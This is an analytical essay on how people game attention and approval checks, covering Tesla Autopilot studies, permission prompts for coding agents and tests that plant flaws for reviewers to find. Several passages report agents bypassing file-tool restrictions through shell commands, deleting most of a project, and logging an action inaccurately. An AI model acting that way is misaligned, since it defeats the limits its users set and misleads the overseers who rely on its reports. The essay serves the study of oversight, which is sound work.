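In *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024), Mueller, Gershon and colleagues from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied drivers of the 2020 Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot, Tesla's basic partial automation system. Twelve of the drivers were men, and the average age was 39. After half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour on the road, they used the car as their own while cameras filmed their faces, hands and the car's display.

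The car checked for attention with a sensor that measured turning force on the steering wheel. The sensor registered a small nudge but not a hand resting still on the wheel. Drivers could also pass the check by turning the scroll wheels that adjust the set speed.

If the car detected none of these for a time, it silently showed a small picture of hands on a wheel, a written message and a flashing blue light for up to about 15 seconds. Then the hands turned red and a tone sounded. If the driver still did nothing, a continuous tone sounded while the car slowed down, and the driver could not use Autopilot again for the rest of the trip.

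The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and set off 3,858 reminders, about one every three miles. They stopped 98% of the reminders in the silent first stage.

| Week | First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

At 60 miles an hour, the interval between first-stage reminders shrank from nearly four minutes to about three. The share of reminders that escalated fell from one in 22 in the first week to one in 124 in the fourth.

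### What the drivers learned

The drivers seem to have learned that the silent stage had no penalty, and to have waited for it before touching the wheel. If they had only become more attentive, they should have set off fewer reminders of both kinds. If they had become habituated and stopped noticing the reminders, more of the reminders would have escalated.

The video supports this. From ten seconds before each first-stage reminder to ten seconds after it, the share of time drivers had both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth. The share spent looking away from both the road and the display rose by 9 points, as did the share spent on things like handling a phone, eating or talking to a passenger.

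Drivers whose hands were off the wheel when a reminder began took about 2.8 seconds to put one back, in both the first week and the fourth. But by the fourth week, they let go again about a second sooner after the reminder stopped than in the first.

It is hard to say how much of this is gaming and how much is risk compensation. A driver who nudges the wheel while reading a text message is gaming the check. If the same driver picked up the phone because they expected a reminder to come in time, that was risk compensation. Both could happen within ten seconds. Every driver in the study had the reminders, so the researchers couldn't measure what people would have done without them.

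Not every nudge was an attempt to get round the check. In 52% of the first-stage reminders with usable video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel, as Tesla required, but was not turning it hard enough for the sensor to detect. After a few dozen of these false alarms, a sensible driver will conclude that the check is about nudging. In *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024), IIHS president David Harkey says that drivers who learn that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds" will do exactly that.

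The reminders also drew people's eyes off the road. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before a first-stage reminder and 56% of the time during it, mostly because they turned to the display to see the message. Over a typical three-second reminder, they watched the road for about 0.6 seconds less. That is a small reduction, but it happened every few minutes, and about half the time the drivers had been holding the wheel all along.

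### Reminders and lockouts did change behaviour

The same results show that drivers respond to these measures. Escalated reminders fell by 64%, which means people disliked the tones and the slowdown enough to avoid them. First-stage reminders also had an immediate effect. Drivers had both hands off the wheel 48% of the time in the ten seconds before a reminder and 35% in the ten seconds after. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, told IIHS that escalating reminders are "very effective in getting drivers to change their behavior", but that better safeguards are needed to turn the change into more attentive driving.

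There is much less evidence on lockouts. Only four drivers had any, and one of them had 12 of the 16, so the fall from nine lockouts a week to one mostly reflects that driver. Three of the four tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, and two of them tried within two seconds at least once. They may not have understood the message.

In eight of the nine lockouts with usable video, the driver had a hand on the wheel when the reminder began. Some of these drivers may have thought they were doing what the car required. They could have learned to avoid lockouts simply by finding out that a resting hand doesn't count, without gaming the check or paying more attention.

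It isn't clear whether the drivers were safer by the end of the month, because they were swapping long lapses for short, frequent ones. Suppose a driver can avoid a hazard only by looking up within four seconds of its appearance. A single 20-second lapse then contains 16 seconds when a new hazard would be unavoidable. Five four-second lapses add up to the same time but contain no such seconds. But ten six-second lapses contain 20, which is worse than the single long lapse. So the drivers' safety depends on both the length and the number of lapses. Mueller and colleagues can't settle this, because they analysed behaviour only around the reminders, not distraction over whole trips.

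The sample was also small, at fourteen drivers. They set off an average of 276 reminders each, with a standard deviation of 381, so a few drivers must have supplied much of the data. All of them were new to both the car and Autopilot, and their habits may not have settled after four weeks.

### How Tesla's check has changed since

The cars in the study ran software from 2021 and 2022, and Tesla has since replaced much of the check. In December 2023 it recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's controls against misuse. Four months later the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating whether the fix was good enough. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) reports 20 crashes of concern and Tesla's statement that part of the fix required the owner to opt in and could easily be reversed by a driver.

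In 2024 Tesla made the camera inside the car its main way of judging attention. Notebookcheck reports that the car went back to the steering-wheel check when the camera could not see well enough, for example because the driver wore sunglasses and a low-brimmed hat. A later update tracks more precisely where the driver is looking (Tesla North, *Tesla Rolls Out Smarter Driver Monitoring With FSD Update in 2026.14.6.7*, 2026).

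Tesla's penalties now extend beyond a single trip. According to the *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* section of the owner's manual, a driver who ignores several warnings gets a "strikeout" and loses the system for the rest of that drive. Tesla suspends the system for a week after five strikeouts, but forgives a strikeout after three and a half days without another. The driver with 12 lockouts in the study must have had at least five in the first week, so this rule would probably have suspended that driver's access within that week.

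A nudge of the wheel should therefore no longer be enough in ordinary conditions. But if the camera system warns drivers only after repeated glances away, they can learn how long they can look away without a warning, much as the 14 drivers learned about the silent stage. People may also interfere with the camera. Shepardson reported that Representative Krishnamoorthi, in a letter to the US transportation secretary about sleeping Tesla drivers, asked whether the regulator had evaluated the safeguards with the camera obstructed, or with hats or sunglasses hiding the driver's eyes.

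### Weights, gadgets and imitation typing

Learning a reminder's timing takes practice, and the driver still has to respond every few minutes. A defeat device removes even that effort.

Attention checks are older than computers. On many trains the driver must keep pressing a handle or pedal, called a dead-man's control, and the brakes come on if the pressure stops, which protects passengers if the driver collapses. Holding a pedal down for hours is tiring, and some drivers have used a weight or a wedge instead. The control can also fail when no one is trying to defeat it. In 2003 a derailment at Waterfall, near Sydney, killed seven people. The official inquiry concluded that the driver had suffered a heart attack and that the weight of the driver's legs had kept the pedal down.

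The best-known device for cars was the Autopilot Buddy, which its seller marketed as a "nag reduction device" for Teslas. It stopped the car from warning drivers who had taken their hands off the wheel. NHTSA's *CONSUMER ADVISORY* (2018) announced that the regulator had sent the company a cease-and-desist letter, giving it ten days to certify that it had stopped marketing, selling and distributing the device in the United States. The regulator had authority over the product because it counts such accessories as motor vehicle equipment. Acting against one seller was also much easier than finding every driver who had bought the device.

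The word "nag" suggests that buyers found the safety warnings annoying. If the reminders in 2018 were wrong as often as they were in the later study, some buyers may have wanted to stop false alarms rather than to look away. But the device also suppressed justified warnings, so even buyers who meant to pay attention would have had no reminder when their attention slipped.

Drivers kept using such devices after the letter. In November 2022 Tesla began to detect them, and the next month drivers were sharing pictures of a new alert to remove the device from the wheel. Tesla North's *Here's Tesla's New Alert Punishing Autopilot Defeat Devices* (2022) reports that one driver said a friend had just received a strike for using a counterweight. Tesla now warns in its manual that anyone who uses a device to get round the monitoring may lose the feature permanently.

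Some employers measure the keyboard and mouse activity of office staff who work from home, and some of those staff fake it with gadgets or programs. In 2024 the US bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees over simulated keyboard activity, according to disclosures it filed with the financial industry's regulator.

The use of gadgets that fake mouse movement is the closest comparison for how people might get round OpenAI's watch mode, which paused Operator when the user became inactive. People who supervise an agent well may hardly touch the keyboard or mouse, because they are reading. A check based on mouse movement would interrupt them as often as someone who was asleep, so careful supervisors could end up using the same gadget as careless ones.

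### Settings that switch the prompts off

Claude Code users can avoid most permission prompts by using the product's own settings. Anthropic published figures on these settings from June 2026, two months before it made the automated reviewer the default for most new sessions.

| What Anthropic measured | Share |
|---|---|
| Active command-line users who had written a rule that pre-approves shell commands | 49.5% |
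| Users who had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that began in bypass mode | 25% |

A rule that pre-approves commands can be sensible, such as one that lets the agent run a project's tests without asking, but most of the rules seem to be far broader than that. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow anything run through a general-purpose tool such as Python, which is almost the same in practice. The way these figures add up suggests that they are percentages of all active users. If so, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had effectively approved everything. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

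The 62% is harder to interpret because it combines people who work in bypass mode all day with people who once clicked "don't ask again" for a single harmless command. It is therefore weak evidence of how many people have given up on prompts. The 25% is a share of sessions, and a fairly small group of heavy users could account for many of those sessions.

Anthropic published these figures to make its case for the automated reviewer, but they are useful because they come from settings rather than self-reports. Anthropic evidently considers the broad rules dangerous. When the automated reviewer is on, Claude Code suspends any rule that would let the agent run arbitrary code, since those commands would otherwise skip the review. The rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

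Some users probably don't realise how much they have approved. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reproduces a prompt in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, requested permission to run a short script that would replace one word in one file. One option was to approve the script and never be asked again about the editing command it used. The prompt didn't explain that this command can change any file the user can change. A user who picked that option in a hurry would not be gaming the check or making much of an informed decision to switch it off.

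### What happened to people's files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports of problems with 13 agent products, collected from public sources between February 2024 and March 2026. In 158 of them, someone had suffered confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrated a way to attack an agent, and 83 described a weakness that had not yet hurt anyone. In 80 of the 290, users had let the agent act without asking.

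Among the confirmed incidents and demonstrated attacks, 42% affected something outside the project folder, such as system files, personal documents or passwords. In 40% of the losses where the researchers could tell whether the user had recovered the data, at least some of the data was permanently lost. In one case, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

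Automatic approval probably makes agents more dangerous, but these reports aren't enough to show it. The 80 cases are 28% of the total, and a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions begin in bypass mode. Going by those two numbers alone, automatic approval is only slightly more common in the reports than in ordinary use. The comparison is very rough, since the reports cover other products and an earlier period. Most also come from pages where people complain about software faults, and someone who had knowingly turned off every safeguard might be too embarrassed to complain.

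The reports show more clearly that people who want to escape a check sometimes lose a real protection along with it. Some coding agents run commands inside a sandbox and, when a command fails there, ask whether to run it again outside. According to the study, repeated requests push users to disable the sandbox entirely. Users who do this to reduce interruptions also give the agent access to everything on the computer.

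Agents also get round restrictions without the user's help. In 77 of the reports, the rules on an agent's built-in file tools did not cover the commands it ran directly. For example, an agent that could not read a file with its file tool might read it with a shell command. So even a developer who keeps every restriction switched on can't assume that the restrictions will work.

### Who gains and who bears the harm

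Bypass mode and a program that answers "yes" to every prompt leave the agent equally free. The difference is in what other people know.

| What the person does | Who is misled | Who gains | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudges the wheel while using a phone | The carmaker | The driver | The driver, passengers and other road users |
| Imitates typing for a workplace monitor | The employer | The employee | Mostly the employer |
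| Runs a program that approves every prompt | The employer, and anyone who relies on the record | The developer | The developer, the employer and its customers |
| Uses bypass mode on a personal project | Nobody | The developer and the agent's maker | Mostly the developer |
| Uses bypass mode on an employer's systems | Perhaps customers, who assume someone is checking | The developer, the agent's maker and perhaps the employer | The employer and its customers |

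Suppose two developers at the same company have stopped reading approval prompts. The first switches to bypass mode. Their employer can see the setting and respond, perhaps by moving the agent into a sandbox or removing its access to customer records. The second leaves bypass mode off and lets a program click "approve". The employer sees a long list of approvals and has no reason to add protection. If the agent then deletes a database, it will look from the record as if a person considered the command and allowed it.

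Gaming is therefore worse than opting out openly, even when the person pays equally little attention. Opting out isn't always a failure of supervision. For example, a developer who runs an agent on a disposable machine with no passwords or private data has very little for a prompt to protect.

But being open with an employer doesn't protect a customer who never agreed to the risk. Crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot show that the harm can also reach bystanders. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle, an object or a person in its path. The crashes killed 14 people and injured 49. In one, a Tesla travelling at highway speed in North Carolina struck a child who was getting off a school bus. NHTSA found that drivers had crashed while meeting Tesla's requirements for attention at the time, but it does not say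 whether any of them had used a trick to do so.

The company that supplies the setting also benefits from it. Agents that don't stop to ask get more done, which makes them easier to sell. Anthropic says business users of the automated reviewer complete about 25% more code changes than others, although the most productive developers may have been the first to adopt it. When a company builds an off switch into its product and warns people to use it carefully, the company and the user get most of the benefit of the convenience, while some of the risk falls on people who chose neither the product nor the setting. NHTSA doubted Tesla's fix partly because it was easy to reverse. By the same reasoning, a permission prompt that anyone can turn off permanently with one click offers a company's customers little assurance.

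### Can a person delegate the check to a program?

Online surveys also use attention checks, which typically tell respondents to pick a particular answer to show that they are reading the questions. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI program that filled in surveys as an invented person, and it passed more than 99% of the standard attention checks.

This result shows that a correct answer is no longer good evidence that a person read the question. It matters less for permission prompts that only ask for approval, because a few lines of ordinary code could always approve every one. But AI can pass a harder check, such as one that asks the developer to explain what a command does before approving it. The developer could paste the command into a chatbot and return its explanation unread.

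Westwood's experiment also measured what a program can do, not how often people use one. Someone paid for each completed survey has a reason to automate the answers and loses nothing if they are wrong. A developer whose own files are at risk has much more reason to want a real check, and one who doesn't want it can switch to bypass mode instead of faking a response. Developers are probably most tempted to cheat where an employer forbids bypass mode and counts approvals as proof of supervision.

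Delegating a check to an AI program isn't always gaming, either. Claude Code's automated reviewer checks commands in place of a person, and it caught far more dangerous ones than Anthropic's human testers did. Unlike the lunch-break program, it examines each command, can refuse it, and records that software made the decision. A developer who privately set up a second model to judge the prompts might well supervise the agent better than before, but their employer would still be wrong to believe that a person had read the prompts.

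## Does passing a check show that someone is paying attention?

A driver can pass an attention check without cheating and still fail to supervise the car. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports test-track experiments in which 76 drivers supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes. The car ahead then changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag in their path. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 crashed while looking at the object.

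These drivers apparently saw the object and expected the car to deal with it. Requiring them to hold the wheel did not change how they responded, and only drivers with high trust in the automation crashed. The simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* found a milder version of the same problem. Drivers using hands-off automation mostly looked at hazards as early as they did when driving themselves, but took longer to respond.

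A check can only measure something a machine can detect, which is usually the first of several steps the supervisor has to take.

| Signal | What it establishes | What the supervisor still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Turning force on the wheel | Something moved the wheel | Look at the road, notice a hazard and act |
| Gaze towards the windscreen | The eyes point that way | Take in the hazard and realise the car won't avoid it |
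| A click on "approve" | A person or program pressed the button | Read the command, work out its effect and judge it |
| An open, active page | The page is in view and the device has had some input | Watch the agent and recognise a mistake |

### How much a pass is worth

The value of a pass depends on how often inattentive people also pass. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose half of 100 supervisors are paying attention. Attentive people pass a check 98% of the time and inattentive people 90% of the time, so 49 of the first 50 pass and 45 of the second. The chance that someone who passed was paying attention is

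49 / (49 + 45) ≈ 52%

The chance that a person was attentive was already 50% before the check, so the employer learns almost nothing from a pass. A failure is more informative, since five of the six people who fail are inattentive. A check like this can catch some inattentive people, but it can't show that everyone else is paying attention.

Making the check easier for attentive people would hardly help, because the figure would rise only to 53% even if all of them passed. Making it harder for inattentive people to pass raises the figure much faster, which is the idea behind seeded tests.

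| Inattentive people who pass | Chance that someone who passed was attentive |
|---|---|
| 90% | 52% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 10% | 91% |

Repeating a weak check helps less than it seems to. Ten passes in a row would raise the 52% to about 70% if each were independent evidence, but they aren't independent, because a driver who has learned when to nudge the wheel can keep passing without paying attention.

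### Wheel sensors and cameras

A wheel sensor doesn't detect where the driver is looking, and about half of the reminders in the Tesla study went to drivers who already had a hand on the wheel. A camera pointed at the driver's face gives more direct evidence of attention, but two fatal crashes in 2024 showed how a distracted driver can still pass a camera check.

Both crashes involved a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode that hit stationary vehicles at over 70 miles an hour. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, reported on them in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). In San Antonio, the camera system recorded where the driver looked in the last five seconds:

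| Where the driver looked | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Console screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Console screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Console screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

The system gave its first warning after five continuous seconds of looking away, and each glance at the road restarted the count. The driver looked at the road for a total of one second out of five, in glances too short to recognise a stopped car, but the system classed the driver as attentive.

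A stricter rule could have detected the San Antonio driver's inattention. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, calls for a warning when a driver has looked away for a total of ten seconds out of 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. NTSB estimates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. But another warning might not have prevented it. The driver had already received two, the second eight seconds before the impact, and was soon looking at the console again.

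In the Philadelphia crash, the camera system recorded the driver looking towards the windscreen throughout the last five seconds. An image from two seconds before the impact showed a rectangular object, probably a phone, in the driver's hand at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another driver in the same position in a similar car and asked him to look at a phone held there. The system classified his gaze as "Front Windshield". The camera sat on the steering column facing the driver, so its view didn't include the space between the wheel and the windscreen. The phone was probably not the only cause of the crash, because the driver was also impaired and going 72 miles an hour in a 45 zone.

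The next table compares a wheel sensor with the camera system in these Fords. In every row but the first, the driver occasionally nudges the wheel.

| What the driver is doing | Wheel sensor | Ford's camera system |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the road with a hand resting still on the wheel | Warns | No warning |
| Reading a phone held low | No warning | Warns after five seconds |
| Looking at a screen, with brief glances at the road | No warning | No warning |
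| Reading a phone held at the top of the wheel | No warning | No warning |
| Watching the road but expecting the car to brake | No warning | No warning |

Better software and a second camera could probably fix the problems in the third and fourth rows. The last row describes the drivers who crashed on the test track. No measurement of their hands or eyes at that moment would have identified them, but their earlier behaviour might have. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) analysed whole drives by 54 of the participants and found three patterns associated with crashing, all visible before the object appeared.

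Cameras are still a clear improvement on wheel sensors alone, and they are becoming standard. The European Union has required distraction warnings based on the driver's gaze in all new cars since July 2026, and Carscoops expects the United States to follow (*Every New Car In Europe Now Spies On Your Face*, 2026).

### Watching an agent on manipulative pages

People who oversee a web agent can also look in the right place and miss the problem. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using websites built with manipulative designs, such as a pre-ticked box that shares the user's data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's Operator on eight others, with one manipulative design per task. They oversaw the agent by watching a recording of its work. Letting the recording run counted as approval, and skipping it counted as disagreement.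 The researchers didn't tell participants the study was about manipulation.

The overseers seemed to do well. They avoided nine of the 16 designs every time, and their avoidance rate was higher than that of people working alone on ten designs, the same on four and lower on two. (The text of the paper claims an improvement on 14, but its table doesn't support that.)

Much of this success was probably due to Operator. In an earlier part of the study, Operator had avoided 11 of the designs without help, so an overseer who just let the recording run would probably have scored well on those. On the other five, Operator had stopped to ask the user, and the overseers did worst on these.

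| Design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Confusingly worded consent question | 45% | 82% |
| Harmful setting selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Forced disclosure of personal information | 25% | 50% |
| Relevant information disguised as unimportant | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |

On average, overseers avoided these five designs 54% of the time, compared with 33% for people working alone. Oversight seems to have helped, but it failed nearly half the time on the decisions that Operator had left to a person. Each percentage comes from only about 11 people, so the difference on any single design could be due to chance.

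The overseers often avoided the manipulation without noticing it, because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This caution is useful, but it depends on the agent doing something that looks odd.

Participants tended to miss whatever the agent wasn't looking at. One said of the products on a page, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Participants reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of the tasks they oversaw and 59% of those they did alone. Thirteen of the 22 also had to guess why the agent had made its choices, which took their attention away from the page.

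This experiment is the closest available test of OpenAI's watch mode, which checked that a user was present and active. All the participants were present, and most were following the agent's work.

### Six coding tasks, two hidden defects

The controlled experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* measured supervision in more ways than any of these studies. Each of 36 people used a coding agent on six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code that visibly failed the built-in tests for another, and code with a silent defect for the third, meaning that it passed the built-in tests but broke a stated requirement. The researchers warned participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

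One task was to add up a gym member's charges and refunds, and its silent defect was that the code ignored refunds. The example supplied with the task might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). Between rounds, they saw how their first solutions had performed, and some concluded that the tasks contained traps. They were no more likely to run extra checks in the second round, but their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better. Practice may also explain some of the improvement.

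The rates differed even more between tasks, from 8% for the hardest defect to 75% for the missing refunds. Skill seemed to matter too, though these groups were small: the seven advanced programmers fixed 57% and the six beginners fixed 17%. People who often used AI agents did no better than others. The overall rate of 39% is therefore a poor guide to how many real defects developers catch, especially since the tasks were short and one participant said they "felt low stakes".

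Participants' confidence didn't indicate who had missed something. They handed over 34 of the 43 silent defects they failed to fix (79%) with a confidence of 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence fell only slightly after they saw their first results, from 4.17 to 4.09.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a new interface for reviewing a web agent's work and tested it on 12 people. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. In an earlier study with the original display, one participant ordered a pizza and two side dishes. The agent logged that it had added three items to the cart, but the cart held only two. The participant read the log and believed it, so they would have passed a check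 for whether they had read it despite missing the error.

Passing tests can mislead people in the same way. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that some developers treat test results as guarantees that an agent's code is correct. This shortcut is reasonable only if the tests cover what might be wrong.

### After a visible failure

In *Looks Fine to Me*, an obvious mistake may have made people check the agent's work more carefully, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when the agent did one task correctly in between.

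The second figure comes from only six people, most of whom contributed two tasks. The paper's totals are also slightly inconsistent. Its overall rate for defects after a failure implies 14 successes, but the two groups add up to 13. If the missing success belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles to 18%. The researchers call the difference between the groups suggestive. It remained after they allowed for task difficulty, but only two of the six tasks appeared in both groups.

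Fading alertness also doesn't explain this result. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the round's visible failure. If a failure made people more careful and the effect then wore off, they should have returned to about that rate and fixed about four of the 11. Perhaps a correct task after a failure is especially reassuring because the agent seems to have recovered, or the six people may have been weaker at finding defects.

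If a larger study confirmed the pattern, it would be a problem for permission prompts, because dangerous commands are rare and most of them will come after a run of harmless ones rather than right after a scare.

### Signals that track supervision

Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* wore smart glasses that recorded their eye movements and a watch that measured heart and breathing signals. No heart or breathing measure reliably separated the defects people fixed from those they missed. People's gaze settled on fewer points per minute in successful tasks overall, but the pattern reversed among the 16 participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other. The eye measures did not capture which lines of code people looked at, so more specific gaze data might still be useful.

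The time participants spent on a task was more informative. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. They also spent more of the successful tasks not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

However, some of the extra time must have come after people found the defect, because they then had to repair it and test the repair. Time is also hard to compare between tasks. People fixed the missing refunds more often than any other defect, yet that task took the least time on average. A very quick approval of a long command is good evidence that nobody read it, but the developer may simply have been away from the computer during a slow one.

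People's ratings of their own thoroughness were also somewhat informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The 16 participants with one success and one miss rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, out of 5, on the task where they succeeded. Such ratings would probably become useless if an employer used them to judge staff, because everyone would learn to report being thorough.

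The content of a person's checks revealed more than whether they had made any. The table shows the share of silent defects that participants fixed, grouped by what they did.

| What the participant did | Tasks | Defects fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks with a silent defect | 71 | 28 | 39% |
| Made any check beyond the compulsory tests | 65 | 28 | 43% |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 26 | 65% |
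| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 26 | 74% |

Much like the pass in the illustration, knowing that someone made an extra check raises the chance that they fixed the defect by only four percentage points, compared with 26 points for knowing that they tested something specific to the task. The last row is less useful in practice because the researchers had to know where the defect was to identify revealing evidence. Even then, people misread the evidence in five of the 35 cases.

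Turning force on a steering wheel, mouse movement, an open page and a click on "approve" therefore show little more than that someone is there. Gaze is better evidence, because a driver who isn't looking at the road can't be supervising the car, but the test-track drivers show that looking isn't enough. The best evidence is something that is hard to produce without understanding the work, such as a test aimed at a particular requirement or refusing a command that really was dangerous.

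## Checks that are harder to game, and what could replace them

A check is easy to game if people can predict when it will come or answer it without doing the work. Designers can make the timing unpredictable, plant dangers that only a careful reader would catch, and penalise people who fail. They can also ask for approval less often and give better information when they do. Alternatively, they can use a model instead of a person to approve actions, or keep dangerous actions out of the agent's reach so that nobody has to spot them.

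### Unpredictable timing

Suppose a supervisor gains *g* by looking away for a while. Let *p* be the chance that a check catches them, and *F* what it costs them if it does. On average they gain *g* and lose *p* × *F*, so looking away doesn't pay if

*p* × *F* > *g*

A bus company relies on this condition when it inspects few tickets but charges a large fine. A large *F* can make up for a small *p*, but not if *p* is zero.

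A car's camera might check the driver's eyes for an instant every 30 seconds and penalise a driver who is looking elsewhere. A driver who has learned the rhythm can read for almost 30 seconds and look up in time. For that driver *p* is zero, so no penalty is large enough to deter them. If the car instead has a 1 in 30 chance of checking each second, it still checks every 30 seconds on average, but the driver can't use the last check to predict the next. The chance of catching a lapse of *n* seconds is then 1 − (29/30)ⁿ.

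| Length of lapse | Fixed check, driver knows the timing | Fixed check, driver doesn't know the timing | Random check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0% | 17% | 16% |
| 10 seconds | 0% | 33% | 29% |
| 20 seconds | 0% | 67% | 49% |

Random checks catch slightly fewer of the drivers who aren't trying to avoid them, because the checks sometimes bunch together and leave long gaps elsewhere. But only random checks work against a driver who has learned the timing of regular ones. If ten seconds with a text message are worth 50 cents to that driver, a penalty worth more than about $1.75 should deter them.

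Random timing alone wouldn't have fixed the Tesla reminder that 14 drivers learned to wait for. The reminder gave them up to 15 silent seconds to respond, and they needed about three, so they could have waited for a random one too. A random check has to test people without warning, or ask for something they would know only if they had been watching. For example, OpenAI's watch mode could have asked users at random moments what Operator had just done, although this would also have interrupted careful users.

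The condition also assumes that people choose to look away. A developer who approves prompts out of habit isn't weighing a gain against a penalty, so a larger penalty may do little until it makes them notice what they are doing.

### Planting dangers among the real ones

Airport-security officers who inspect X-ray images have much the same problem as a developer with 200 prompts a day, because almost everything they check is harmless. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that making the things people are searching for rarer can by itself raise the share they miss from 10% to between 30 and 40%, or more. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which people missed four times as many targets when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport officers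 also miss more targets when targets are rare.

When targets are rare, people seem to want more evidence before reporting one and may stop searching sooner. This differs from clicking through prompts unread, because it can happen to someone who looks at every image. These tendencies may explain some of the misses in Anthropic's experiment, where each tester saw only one dangerous command per session.

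Many airports use threat image projection, which inserts a stored picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. An officer who reports the weapon learns immediately that it was fictional. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, the system makes targets more frequent, gives officers feedback they would otherwise rarely get, and measures their performance. Officers whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

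Measuring people's performance doesn't necessarily improve it, and the low-prevalence effect has been hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that one team tried, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) got a better result in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, where 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the 250 ordinary trials contained a T. The researchers added 50 trials with feedback, either in one burst or spread throughout. In the spread-out version, every added trial contained a T. Both arrangements helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

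In later experiments, students searched for two different letters, and the benefit depended on how often the added trials contained the same letter. The added trials drew their eyes towards shapes like the ones they had been seeing, but didn't make them inspect more of the display. A company that tests its developers only with planted file deletions might therefore make them better at spotting deletions but not at spotting an upload of customer records.

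The kind of feedback also matters. Caruso and colleagues describe studies in which people who were told after every trial whether they were right became more reluctant to report rare targets, apparently because nearly all the feedback confirmed that no target had been present. Developers get similar feedback each time they approve a command and no harm follows.

Even if seeded tests don't improve anyone's attention, they are much harder to pass without reading than an ordinary check. Someone who catches 14% of dangerous commands, about the average in Anthropic's experiment, passes three seeded tests in a row with a probability of

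0.14 × 0.14 × 0.14 ≈ 0.3%

A careful developer who catches 90% of attention checks still has a 27% chance of missing at least one of three checks, so an employer shouldn't draw conclusions from a single miss.

The 0.3% applies to a person who catches 14% of dangerous commands, and may not apply to a randomly chosen tester. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the average could also mean that 14% of testers catch every dangerous command and the rest catch none. In that case, the 14% who catch every command would pass three tests in a row, and the rest would fail.

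Three seeded commands a day, at 30 seconds each, would take a developer about a minute and a half. Using seeded commands to improve detection could take far longer. Becker's students had one added trial for every five ordinary ones, and at that rate a developer with 200 daily prompts would get 40 more, or 20 minutes of extra reading.

Developers may also resent and distrust an employer who plants fake dangerous commands, and they may start to treat real ones as drills. Refusing a real one isn't always enough, because the command can be the first sign that someone has attacked the agent. Telling developers immediately when a command they refused was a test, as airports do with screeners, should largely solve this problem, because they will know to investigate if no such message appears.

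In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose testing the people who review agents' work at AI companies by planting flaws for them to find. US clinical laboratories already have to take a similar test, in which they process samples whose results the regulator knows and they don't. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people review about 50. Reviewers can't catch flaws in work they never see, so Pistillo and colleagues would plant flaws throughout the agents' work and count how many get past both the monitors and the people. They say that no company has published such a test of its human reviewers. They also warn that a test would probably make reviewers look better than they are, because people take more care when they suspect they are being tested.

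### Penalties and shared control

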